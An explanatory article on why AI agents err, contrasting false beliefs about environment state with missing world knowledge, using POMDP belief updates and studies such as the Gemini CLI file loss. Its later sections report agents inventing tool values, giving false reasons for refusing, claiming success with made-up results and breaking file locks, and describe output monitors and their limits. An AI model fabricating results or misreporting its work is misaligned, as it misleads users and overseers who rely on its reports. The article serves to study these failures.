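# False Beliefs About the Environment and Missing World Knowledge as Causes of AI Agent Errors

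## Two ways an agent can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, acting through software tools and reading the results. Its environment is what it acts on, such as files, databases, websites and running programs. Agents fail for many reasons, including poor planning and clumsy execution. Two others concern what the agent believes or knows. It may hold a false belief about its environment, or it may lack a general fact about how the world works.

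Suppose an agent has to build a small website. It runs a command to create a folder named `site`, sees no error message, and starts writing pages into the folder. However, the command failed and the folder does not exist. The agent understands how folders work, but it is wrong about whether this one exists on this machine at this moment.

Now suppose that the folder does exist, and that the agent uses `cp`, the standard Linux copying command, to copy a finished page into it. The folder already holds an older page of the same name. By default, `cp` overwrites the existing file without warning, so an agent that doesn't know this destroys the older page. This can happen even if the agent listed the folder a second earlier and knows exactly what it contains. It needed to learn how `cp` works from the manual, which listing the folder again would not have taught it.

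### The agent loop

The harness is ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls in the environment and controls what text the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the user's own computer. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message, which ends the cycle, or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list a directory. The harness runs the requested tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its actions, results and written reasoning.

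Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes the same cycle and illustrates it with a request to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits the code, runs the tests again and reports that they all pass. That report is based on the second test run. If the agent had stopped after the edit, it could only have assumed that the tests would pass.

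The model has no direct access to the environment, so it relies on information in its weights and its context. The weights are the numerical parameters set by training, and they can hold general knowledge such as what `cp` does by default or what a tax law requires. They do not change during the run and cannot include current facts such as whether `site` exists on this computer this afternoon. The context is the text the model can see when it chooses its next action. It holds information about the task at hand: instructions, tool definitions, the conversation so far, and the inputs and outputs of earlier tool calls. Codex also adds a short note with the current working directory and the user's shell. The agent can make a new observation by calling another tool, whose output is then added to the context.

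An agent's observations can become outdated. The output of a directory listing, for example, stays in the context even if the directory later changes. Bolin explains that when the working directory changes, Codex appends a new note and leaves the old one in place, because each query takes less computation if the beginning of the context is unchanged. Codex adds no such note when another program deletes a file. When the context nears its limit, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

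### The standard model of partial observation

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting without a full view of one's situation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with the example of a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but its movements and sensors are unreliable, and it may mistake a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, but unable to tell which floor.

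Leaving aside rewards, the model has these parts:

- The hidden state, s, is how the environment really is at a given moment, whatever the agent believes. For the website, one state has the folder `site` in it and another does not.
- The action, a, is what the agent does, such as issuing a command.
- The observation, o, is what the agent sees afterwards, such as an error message or nothing at all.
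- The transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), is the probability that the environment ends up in state s′ if it was in state s and the agent took action a. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, give the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and changes nothing in the other 10%, because of network delay or a system error.
- The observation rule, Ω(o | s′, a), is the probability of seeing o when the agent has taken action a and the environment is now in state s′.

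Since the agent cannot see s, it needs a belief, b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After each action and observation it should replace b with a new belief, b′:

b′(s′) ∝ Ω(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The calculation has two steps. First, the sum Σₛ predicts how likely s′ is after the action. For every state s that the environment may have been in, it multiplies the probability b(s) that the agent gave to that state by the chance T(s′ | s, a) of getting from there to s′, then adds the results. Second, multiplying by Ω corrects the prediction by favouring the states in which the actual observation was likely. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent does this calculation for every s′ and then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) admit in *Belief-State Engine* that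 an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction, which gives wrong beliefs whenever an action can change the state.

Uncertainty about s and randomness in T are easy to confuse. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes. Imagined futures of the lane change may differ because another car may already be in the blind spot, or because traffic moves unpredictably. A glance over the shoulder shows whether a car is in the blind spot but does little to make the traffic more predictable.

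A language-model agent does not carry out this calculation. In the common ReAct design, which alternates written reasoning with actions, the history of actions and observations keeps growing, and the model has to infer the present state from it implicitly, as *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) explains. As a result, according to Chattopadhayay and Halder, two histories that justify exactly the same belief can lead to different actions because their wording or order differs. The formula is therefore a standard for what an agent ought to believe given what it has seen. A real agent's belief is whatever its actions and written reasoning assume.

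### A worked example

Suppose the command that creates the folder `site` fails 2% of the time. Half of the failures print an error message, and the other half print nothing, just as a success does. The agent knows that the folder does not exist yet, runs the command and sees no output.

| | Before the command | Prediction, using T | After silence, using Ω | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folder exists | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.99 ≈ 99% |
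| Folder missing | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.99 ≈ 1% |

Silence has cut the chance of failure from 2% to about 1%. It is only weak evidence of success, because a silent failure (one that gives no clear sign) looks the same. Listing the parent directory shows whether the folder exists. Listing changes nothing, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was. The name `site` appears if and only if the folder exists, so one of the two probabilities goes to 1 and the other to 0.

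An agent can learn a good deal about where it is from not seeing something, but how much it learns depends on the rules of its environment. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal on the third. The agent can tell the goal from the other squares but cannot tell the others apart. It starts out believing that it is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares, and tries to move east, which works 90% of the time and otherwise sends it west. If it does not see the goal, the probabilities it assigns to the first, second and fourth squares become 10%, 45% and 45%. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they become 10%, 16% and 74%.

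The agent is right to be 99% confident that the folder exists, but the folder is still missing in one out of 99 silent runs. An agent that goes ahead in that run acts on a false belief even though its rules and arithmetic are correct. Whether listing the directory first is worth the extra step depends on what is at stake.

### State errors

A state error is an error caused by a false belief about the current state of the environment. In the notation above, the weight of b is on a state that the environment is not in. State tracking means keeping b correct as actions and events change the environment.

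An agent can make state errors even when it knows every rule. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) introduces ListWorld, a game in which the agent must shorten a list by removing items one at a time by their position. The prompt contains all the rules, and no chance is involved. But each removal shifts the positions of the items behind it, and the game gives only minimal feedback, so the agent has to work out the current list from the original list and its own past moves. If it loses track, it removes the wrong item.

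False beliefs about the state also differ in whether they were ever true. The belief that `site` exists was never true, because the command had failed before the belief arose. Suppose instead that the command worked, the agent confirmed this with a listing, and a clean-up program deleted the folder ten minutes later. The agent now has a stale belief, one that was true when formed but has since become false. An agent that misjudges a failed command has usually inferred too much from an observation, which is a fault in the correction step of the update. An agent with a stale belief interpreted its observation correctly but then failed to allow for changes made by other programs and people, which is a fault in the prediction step. A check directly after the command catches the failed creation but not a later deletion.

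### Knowledge gaps

World knowledge consists of facts that hold beyond the current task, such as how a tool behaves or what a law says. A knowledge gap is missing world knowledge that the task needs. In the model, it appears as a wrong or missing T or Ω, or as a wrong starting belief. The agent that overwrote a page with `cp` had a wrong T because it expected the older file to survive. An agent that misreads an error message has a wrong Ω.

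Errors in an agent's starting beliefs are less obvious. Kumar and colleagues tested agents in ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. One task was to heat an egg, which the game had put in the garbage can. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of moves. Its expectations would have been sensible in a real kitchen, but this game never puts eggs in some of the places it searched. When the agent could ask for a list of the places where the game might put an egg, it tried the fridge, the countertop and the microwave, asked again, and found the egg.

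The 1998 model excludes such gaps because the robot has "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and can be wrong only about its location. An agent built on a language model has to supply its own T and Ω, mostly from its weights, and they may be wrong.

Kumar and colleagues found that helping agents with the state and helping them with the rules had partly separate benefits. The agents could consult a tracker of the current state, a check on whether a proposed action was valid, or both. For a small Llama model in ALFWorld, each aid improved performance alone, and having both improved it further. The trackers were hand-written for each game, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show how often agents lack either kind of help in ordinary use.

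### How the two become entangled

A wrong rule also produces a wrong belief. If the agent in the silent command example thinks every failure prints an error message, it sets Ω(silence | folder missing) to 0 instead of the true value, 0.5. After a silent run, it then calculates a probability of exactly 0 that the folder is missing, although the folder is missing in one silent run out of 99. A wrong T also distorts the belief. An agent that assumes a 20% failure rate calculates an 11% chance of a missing folder after the same silence, and may waste effort on checks.

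The two kinds of error can occur together, as they did in one of the failed coding-agent runs examined in *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026). The agent had to create the folder `/srv/shared`. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs other commands with administrator rights, and the shell printed `sudo: not found`. The message means only that the machine has no such program, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without `sudo` and then, after `&&`, used `sudo` for something else. The same message came back. A shell runs what follows `&&` only if what precedes it has succeeded, so the message was a sign that the folder now existed. The agent took it as confirmation that it lacked permission, and built the shared folder in the wrong place.

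Here a wrong Ω led to a wrong b, which caused the failure. Zhao and colleagues classify the run as a false premise, their term for acting on an unverified assumption about the task or environment, because the information needed to avoid the mistake was already available in the environment. They reserve "knowledge gap" for an agent that lacks the required domain, tool or API knowledge (an API is the interface through which programs call one another). That is fair, but one could also say that the agent did not know what the message meant. A knowledge gap caused the state error, so a count of errors will depend on which of the two the annotator records.

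A false belief about the environment can also lead an agent to adopt a false general rule. An agent that wrongly believes `site` exists, and then fails to write a page there, may decide that the writing tool is broken and carry that rule into its later work.

The line between state and rule is also partly a modelling choice. In a Bayes-adaptive POMDP, the agent is unsure of both, and the model treats both as hidden. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds to the hidden state a set of counts of how often each action in each state has led to each result. In the version that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, the starting belief covers the physical state, the transition rule and the observation rule together, so every knowledge gap becomes uncertainty about one large hidden state. The distinction is still useful because a rule usually outlasts the task,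 while the state can change with every action.

### Rules that hold in one place only

Some facts fit neither description well. For example, the code 3 in one column of a company's database may mean a cancelled order, or a project's tests may run only from one directory. Like world knowledge, such facts last longer than a task, but an agent can learn them only from the environment or from someone who knows it. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) counts them as knowledge, since its "knowledge failures" include missing assumptions about the environment as well as missing domain knowledge and common sense.

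*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer division, in a system that lets an agent learn local rules while the language model itself stays fixed. It writes the agent's belief as b = (z, W). Here z is the current situation, including which objects are present, how they relate and how far the task has got. The system resets z at the start of each episode (a new attempt at a task). W holds the rules by which this particular environment responds to actions, and it carries over between episodes. A general prior, the expectations the model brings from training, underlies both. In the paper's example, an agent has to synthesise a compound X. From its prior, the agent expects X to tolerate temperatures up to 120 °C, but X decomposes at 100 °C. The agent knows how to heat, purify and analyse samples, and may know exactly what is in the flask, but it still ruins the batch because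 it has the wrong limit. Once it has tested the true limit and recorded it in W, it can also use that rule when storing and shipping X.

In one of their ALFWorld runs, an agent holding a mug at a countertop tried to cool it with a fridge on the other side of the kitchen. The game printed "Nothing happens", and the agent never recovered before reaching its limit of 50 decisions. Another version had learned from examples with bread and lettuce that cooling works only at the open fridge. It walked there first and finished in ten decisions. Over 134 tasks, with no memory of earlier episodes apart from the learned rules, the full system raised success from 43% to 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 45% to 76% with GPT-5.4. This household game's odd mechanics may exaggerate the benefit, but both conditions used the same models, so the gain did not come from a better general prior.

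In this terminology, a missing local rule is a knowledge gap because the rule holds beyond the current task. No amount of general training can be relied on to fill that gap. A local rule can also become outdated, as a belief about a folder can. In another game, Wang and colleagues had a blue key open a door for twenty episodes, then made a green key the only one that worked without announcing the change.

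## How an agent comes to believe an action succeeded when it failed

The harm from a single false belief about a file or folder usually builds up over several steps. An action fails, but the result that reaches the agent's context doesn't clearly show the failure. The agent takes the result as a success and chooses its next actions accordingly. Those actions may do damage or achieve nothing, and at the end the agent reports that the task is complete.

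An agent that wrongly reports success may believe the action worked, which makes the mistake a state error, or it may have claimed success without any grounds for believing it. The final message can read the same in both cases, so the agent's earlier actions are often better evidence. For example, an agent that tries to move files into a folder that was never created is evidently treating the folder as real.

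### The Gemini CLI incident

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was testing Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files there into a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), which draws on Gupta's own report, the agent answered that it could not rename a folder from inside it and proposed creating the new folder and then moving the files.

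The agent ran `mkdir`, which creates a folder, and then `move`, the Windows command for moving files. Gupta reported that `mkdir` had failed and that the agent did not notice. The `move` command can also rename. If its destination is an existing folder, it puts the file inside. If nothing of that name exists, it gives the file that name instead. With three files called `notes.txt`, `plan.txt` and `code.py`, Gupta's account works out like this:

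| Action | What the agent believed | What happened, on Gupta's account |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder | The new folder exists | There is no new folder |
| Move `notes.txt` | The folder holds one file | `notes.txt` becomes a file named `anuraag_xyz project` |
| Move `plan.txt` | The folder holds two files | `plan.txt` takes the same name and overwrites the notes |
| Move `code.py` | The folder holds all three files | `code.py` takes the same name and overwrites the plan |

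Only the contents of `code.py` survive, in a file that bears the name of the intended folder.

Vanlightly, who had read the transcript, recounts in the blog post *Remediation* that the agent then listed the old folder, saw no files and declared this stage complete. But the old folder would be empty whether the files had arrived safely or overwritten one another. Listing the new folder would have shown which had happened. In a read-after-write check like this, the agent reads a change back from the environment before relying on it. According to WinBuzzer, Gupta blamed the lack of such a check after `mkdir`.

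The agent may not have been able to make one, because it may have been writing to a place it could not read. It later told Gupta that its security restrictions kept it from searching outside the project folder, where the new folder was supposed to go.

Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent tried to move the files back from the nonexistent folder, then gave up. It wrote that the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and that it had lost Gupta's data.

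Parts of this story rest on weak evidence. The word "likely" suggests the agent was inferring the failed command afterwards from the text in its context. Gupta admitted knowing almost nothing about the Windows command line and using AI to help write the technical analysis. Commenters on the forum Hacker News disputed that analysis in a discussion that the site frontpage reproduces. The agent had used a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every file, and one commenter wrote that `move` stops with an error when a wildcard would put several files under one name. Another pointed out that the overwriting would have left one file behind, but the recorded output showed none. Some suspected that Gemini CLI's own restrictions had interfered with the commands. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, an entry in a public catalogue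 of AI failures, presents the overwriting only as an allegation.

The table is therefore one reconstruction of what happened to the files, and it may be wrong. The evidence that the agent held a false belief is stronger. The agent sent the files to the new folder, and when Gupta complained, it looked for them there.

### Sixteen steps in the wrong directory

Gupta noticed the problem soon after the agent finished. A false belief can last much longer when later actions work normally. In their study of 1,184 failed coding-agent runs, Zhao and colleagues describe a GPT-5 run where this happened. The agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and change into it. The command printed nothing, just as a successful change of directory would, but the agent was still in `/app`, where it had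 started.

The command searched for `.git`, the hidden folder that marks a repository, worked out which folder contained it and passed that folder to `cd`. The search may have found nothing. The middle step would then have returned `.`, which stands for the current folder, and `cd .` succeeds without going anywhere. Every part of the command would have worked as designed, so even an agent that checked the exit status, the number with which a program signals success or failure, would have seen no error. The agent could have checked its location by running `pwd`, which prints the current folder.

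At step 6 the agent ran two Git commands to set up a branch, and the published record again shows no output. Git normally prints a line whether or not it manages to create a branch, so the missing output was a small warning. From step 7 to step 22 the agent wrote the site's pages in `/app`. These writes succeeded because `/app` is an ordinary folder, so they gave the agent no reason to doubt where it was. At step 23 it tried to add the finished site to the repository, and Git returned the error `not a git repository`.

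Zhao and colleagues place the error that, in hindsight, determined the failure at step 2. The first error message came 21 steps later. The agent seems to have believed it was inside the repository, since an agent that knew it was outside would have had no reason to build the whole site there and then try to add it.

### When a failed call still returns something

An agent can mistake a failed tool call for a success when the tool returns nothing, or when it returns something that looks like an answer. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested the second case in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* by asking a model for values it could get only from a tool, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The model had to call the tool, which never returned a usable value, however often the model retried.

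The experiment used eight types of failure. Two of them, a server error and a timeout, returned the status "error". The other six returned the status "ok", but the value was blacked out, corrupted, out of date, cut off, missing or in the wrong format. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the main analysis covered 688 questions.

Under a typical instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.1% of responses were dishonest by the study's definition. Nearly all of these stated a value the tool had not supplied, and the rest declined to answer but gave a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy. The rate varied from 10% to 25% across all prompts, but it depended far more on whether the tool signalled its failure. Under the same instruction, the rate was zero when the status was "error". When the status was "ok", it ranged from 3.5% for cut-off results to 45.3% for blacked-out values.

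In some of the answers, the model may have trusted the "ok" and so believed that the call had worked. But the study's definition also covers a response that passes on corrupted text, giving the balance as `#Zx!!`. It is hard to see what belief about a bank account that answer could express. The model probably never considered whether the result was usable.

Sethi and colleagues tested a remedy, and the results support this reading. They added a short instruction requiring the model to begin by writing whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and the dishonest share fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. An instruction to check the result, with no set way to report a failure, reduced it only to 6.5%. So the model could usually recognise an unusable result once it had to classify it. The experiment cannot show whether the model had previously overlooked the problem or had noticed it and answered anyway.

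The remedy worked less well in the prompts of existing agent frameworks, where it cut the rate from 12.1% to 5.8% in one case and from 28.3% to 6.1% in another. A model from the same family as the one under test produced the labels, and a person checked only 30 of them.

Incomplete data may not look wrong the way a corrupted balance does. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave agents 30 multi-step tasks with real files and databases. They tested four models in 2,100 runs, breaking one tool in each. In their example of a wrong answer, the agent has to find a company's total revenue, but the tool returns only half of the rows. The agent adds these up correctly and reports 32,000, when the true total is 48,750.

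Partial data led to a wrong answer stated as fact in 38.3% of runs. The figure was 15.3% when the system refused permission and 13.2% when it demanded a login. Since these faults did not all strike the same tools, Kaynar and colleagues ran a further experiment in which only the returned content varied:

| What the broken tool returned | Wrong answer stated as fact | Honest report of failure | Correct answer |
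|---|---|---|---|
| Partial, misleading data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| A valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| An explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Each task had another route to the data, so the agents could still reach a correct answer. Agents that received a denial used that route more often, presumably because they knew they needed it.

Kaynar and colleagues call all the wrong answers fabrications, but the revenue total is better described as the result of a state error. The agent's arithmetic was correct, but it was wrong about how much of the file it had seen. An instruction never to invent data lowered the overall rate of wrong answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, though the rate in the partial-data runs stayed at about 40%. Such an instruction cannot help an agent that has not noticed that data is missing. Written reasoning before each action helped more. Without it,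 the overall rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and the rate in the partial-data runs rose from 38% to 52%.

Wrong answers after a denial are harder to explain this way. The denial was in the agent's context, so an agent that then gave a specific figure usually had no grounds for it. These answers also show that a clear signal is not always enough, even though it eliminated the problem in Sethi and colleagues' simpler setting.

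Agents can overlook plain evidence of failure in other settings too. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected moments from agents' runs when the latest action had not had its expected effect and the context showed this. They froze each run at that point and asked various models for the next action. In one case, an agent was messaging colleagues about their passwords through a chat program. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to switch to Mark Johnson, but it garbled the command and the conversation with Chen stayed open. The agent assumed the switch had worked and sent Johnson's password to Chen.

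Depending on the model, between 20.5% and 56.4% of the next actions at these moments ignored or contradicted what was on the screen. The exact rates deserve little weight, because all of the models date from 2024 or 2025 and the language model that graded the actions agreed with human graders only about three-quarters of the time. The password case differs from Gupta's because the wrong recipient's name was in the agent's context, while Gupta's agent had no clear sign that the folder was missing. A clearer error message would have helped Gupta's agent, but the agent in the password case also needed to compare what it saw with what it had expected.

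### Reports of success

The last step in the chain is the claim that the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such claims with the contents of the databases the agents were supposed to change. It defines a "false success" as a run in which the agent claims completion but the database shows otherwise.

One set of runs came from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as payments, shopping and music. At the end of a task, the agent records its own verdict, "success" or "fail", and a program checks whether the required changes took place. The agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a verdict. These runs used two agent designs and older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two other designs because they always record "success" when they finish. The count also excludes 3,120 runs in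 which the agent stopped without recording a verdict.

The second set contained 9,876 runs of simulated customer service by newer models. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and about 48% in retail, but only 3% in telecom. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have kept the agents from making false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain allowed such checks, and it had only 15 false successes. Most of the runs succeeded, so the 616 false successes amount to about 6% of all runs.

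These figures are weak evidence of what the agents believed. In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent made only calls that read data and then recorded "success". An agent that never tried to send a payment had no failed payment to misread. It may have lost track of what it had done, or recorded "success" simply because tasks usually end that way.

Advani found that false success accounted for 79% of customer service failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, compared with 13% for GPT-5.2. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking explained why the requested action should have worked, then asserted that it had, without checking the database. It predicted the effect of its action but skipped the part of the belief update that corrects the prediction by observation. If the reasoning reflects what drove the answer, the agent held a false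 belief on poor grounds. The reasoning could instead be a justification for an answer that the model would have given anyway.

An agent that invents evidence is less likely to be making an honest mistake. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues examined, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with made-up results. In most of these runs, it began making up results at or after the point where the run could no longer recover. An agent that believes its tests have passed does not need to make up their output, so at least some of these agents were probably responding to signs of failure.

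Another language model cannot reliably catch false success by reading the record of the run. Advani asked five models to pick out the false successes among the customer-service runs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65, even when given the full task requirements. The models tended to take confident closing language as a sign that the work was done.

### Checking before claiming

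A check can fail if it relies on the same information that misled the agent. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that compared the figures in an agent's final answer with what the tools had returned. The monitor sent doubtful answers back for revision, and a second model checked for errors along the way. Wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% in the partial-data runs. A total of 32,000 follows from the rows that the agent received, so the monitor would have had to go back to the file and count the rows to find the error.

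Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, tested a check that examines the finished part itself. Their agents wrote code to build mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, in computer-aided design (CAD) software. The software can measure each part exactly, which leaves little doubt about whether it meets the specification. The study counts a silent failure when the agent declares a part done and the part is a valid solid but fails at least one requirement. Four models each attempted 13 tasks three times, for a total of 156 attempts for each way of working.

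Agents that wrote the code once and never saw the result declared the part done in 153 of 156 attempts. Silent failures made up 22 of the 156 attempts (14.1%). In another setup, the harness built the part and returned its measurements, and it accepted "DONE" only after the agent had seen the measurements of its final version. The harness never reported whether the part had passed. Silent failures fell to 5 (3.2%), and the share of claims that were true rose from 64% to 96%.

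The agents in the second arrangement had both more information and a stricter rule, so Rodrigues and colleagues also tested the information without the rule. The agent received the same measurements but could change its code and declare the part done without waiting for new ones. This produced 14 silent failures, and only 68% of the claims were true. The difference between these 14 failures and the 5 under the rule could still be chance (p = 0.056), and for two of the models the runs without the rule took place three months later than the others. The gap between 68% and 96% true claims is much too large to be chance. Measurements evidently help little if the agent can change the part afterwards and describe the new version without measuring it again.

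One ambiguous specification, for an L-shaped bracket, accounted for many of the failures. Without it, the failure rates were 11.1% for the agents that never saw the result and 1.4% for those that had to measure first. Attempts that included the measurement used about 13 times as much input text.

The agents that never saw their parts could not have misread an observation of them. Their stated confidence averaged 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this may reflect how they usually word their answers more than a firm belief that their code was right. One of the four models gave its confidence as 1.0 whether its part was right or wrong.

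In one of the five silent failures that remained under the strict rule, the agent made a false report without holding a false belief. The agent, running on DeepSeek-V3.2, had to make a bushing (a cylindrical sleeve) with a hole through its full 30 mm length, but the hole stopped at 15 mm. The measurements showed this, and the agent's final reply noted that the hole was only half as long as required but still ended with "DONE", at a confidence of 0.60. Another measurement would not have prevented the false report, because the agent already had the right figure.

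## How a correct belief about the environment goes out of date

An agent's own actions can make a correct belief out of date, as in ListWorld, where each removal shifts the items behind it. Changes made by other people or programs can do this too. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains an online shop and reads in a configuration file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change. The agent later decides that an order of 60 does not ship free, because the old figure is still in its context.

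When a harness compresses a long context into a summary, it may keep an early statement and drop the later correction, so the agent loses a change it had already seen. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites prior work in which compression silently dropped constraints from earlier in the session. An agent can also carry a belief over from a previous task in a memory file or a saved script, and the new session may contain no sign that the belief is out of date.

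An agent can often work out the effects of its own actions from its record of them. Changes from outside can be harder to catch because, as Song and Cai (2026) point out in *Ask the World Before Acting*, that record may show little about them.

Liu and colleagues call an observation stale if it is still in the context but reading the same source again would give a different result. An agent can have a stale observation without a stale belief if it allows for changes it has not seen. Suppose a clean-up program has a 1% chance of deleting a folder each minute. Ten minutes after seeing the folder, the agent should be about 90% confident that it still exists (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and after an hour only about 55%. An agent that stays certain has skipped the prediction step of the belief update.

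### Missing an update and failing to apply it

An agent may hold a stale belief because it was never told about a change, or because it was told and did not apply the update. Checking the environment again helps in the first case but may not in the second, where the new information is already in the context. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the failure to apply an update "state drift". For example, if a research team changes the number of annotations it needs to 1,200, the agent has to use the new number and also recalculate whatever depended on the old one.

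Fan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a version of LongMemEval, a test of memory across many conversations, in which the prompt contains every fact needed for the answer, to rule out missing information as a cause of failure. The model failed 36 of 306 questions. Judge models from two different families both attributed 16 of these failures (44%, or about 5% of all questions) to state drift, more than to any other cause. In another benchmark, the share of failures attributed to drift ranged from 19% in travel tasks to 63.5% in shopping tasks. Human annotators found less drift than the judge models did, so Fan and colleagues treat these shares as upper limits.

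The researchers' own memory system, StateMem, records which facts depend on which others. When a new fact replaces an old one, a program flags everything that depended on the old one for rechecking. In conversations full of revisions, this raised the share of up-to-date answers from 20.5% for the best alternative to 36.3%, both with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though most answers were still wrong. Letting the model reason at length did not improve accuracy on a sample of 50 LongMemEval questions. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

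### The file-lock experiment

Reasoning made a large difference when an agent had to act on a state that kept changing. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, gave an agent three log files and a report. It had to move every unlocked log file into an archive, never touch a locked file, and finish with the report locked. The first message gave the lock state of every file. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program toggled the lock on a random file and announced which file it was, but not whether it was now locked.

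The full history of commands and observations stayed in the prompt, so the agent always had enough information to work out whether each file was locked. A lock's state reverses if it has been toggled an odd number of times since its last known value, and otherwise stays the same. An agent that was 90% sure a file was locked should be only 10% sure after one toggle. The agent could also use a turn to check a file's lock, but it had at most eight turns.

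The two main models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, are small open models that can answer with or without written reasoning. When Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke a lock. The rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3% with reasoning, depending on how much of the earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

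Keeping old reasoning mattered much less than reasoning afresh before each action, but it helped in longer episodes with sixteen turns and seven toggles. In those episodes, Qwen3-8B broke locks in 4.6% of attempts when it only reasoned afresh each time and in 1.7% when it could also see all its earlier reasoning.

An agent's notes can be harmful once they are out of date. Mouseli and Moayedi chose 75 moments at which an earlier reply had correctly described a file as unlocked, then announced a toggle that locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 cases when the prompt held only the earlier commands and observations, and in 31 cases when it also held the model's earlier notes. When notes described a file as locked and no toggle followed, they were still correct and cut unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

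Even when the model reasoned just before acting, it still made 21 unsafe moves out of 75. In all 21, the background program had toggled the same file before, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked. The model may have confused the new announcement with an earlier one. To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with its position in the history and told the model that each was a separate event. In a rerun, the labels cut unsafe moves from 26 to 13 when the model reasoned, but had no clear effect when it did not.

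Qwen3-8B made similar errors about the locks when it answered without reasoning. It was almost always right when the last written value was still current, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When toggles had reversed that value, it scored 0.28, below the guessing level, which means it tended to give the old value. When it reasoned first, it scored 0.77.

### Knowing the lock and breaking it anyway

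If false beliefs about the locks were the whole problem, a correct list of the locks should have solved it. Mouseli and Moayedi tried this at 400 saved decision points, placing an accurate table of every file's lock and location just before the command. Qwen3-8B behaved as follows:

| Text before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
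| Nothing added | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Accurate state table | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| The model's own reasoning | 52 | 3 | 6% |

With the table in its prompt, the model answered every question about the locks correctly, yet it often tried to move files that the table listed as locked. It also checked less and moved more, so it broke more locks in total than it did with no help. Extra text alone did not help either, since a row of dots as long as the model's own reasoning left the share at 47%.

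Reasoning therefore seems to help the agent both work out the current state and connect that state to what it may do, for example by concluding that `beta.log` is locked and must stay where it is. The table provided only the current state.

In the original runs without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the locks of log files 112 times. In 106 of these cases, the last written value was "locked" and no toggle had changed it since. Most of these errors were therefore failures to act on a fact that was still current, so the headline drop from 22.8% to about 2% overstates how much reasoning improves state tracking. The tests with outdated notes are better evidence of that improvement.

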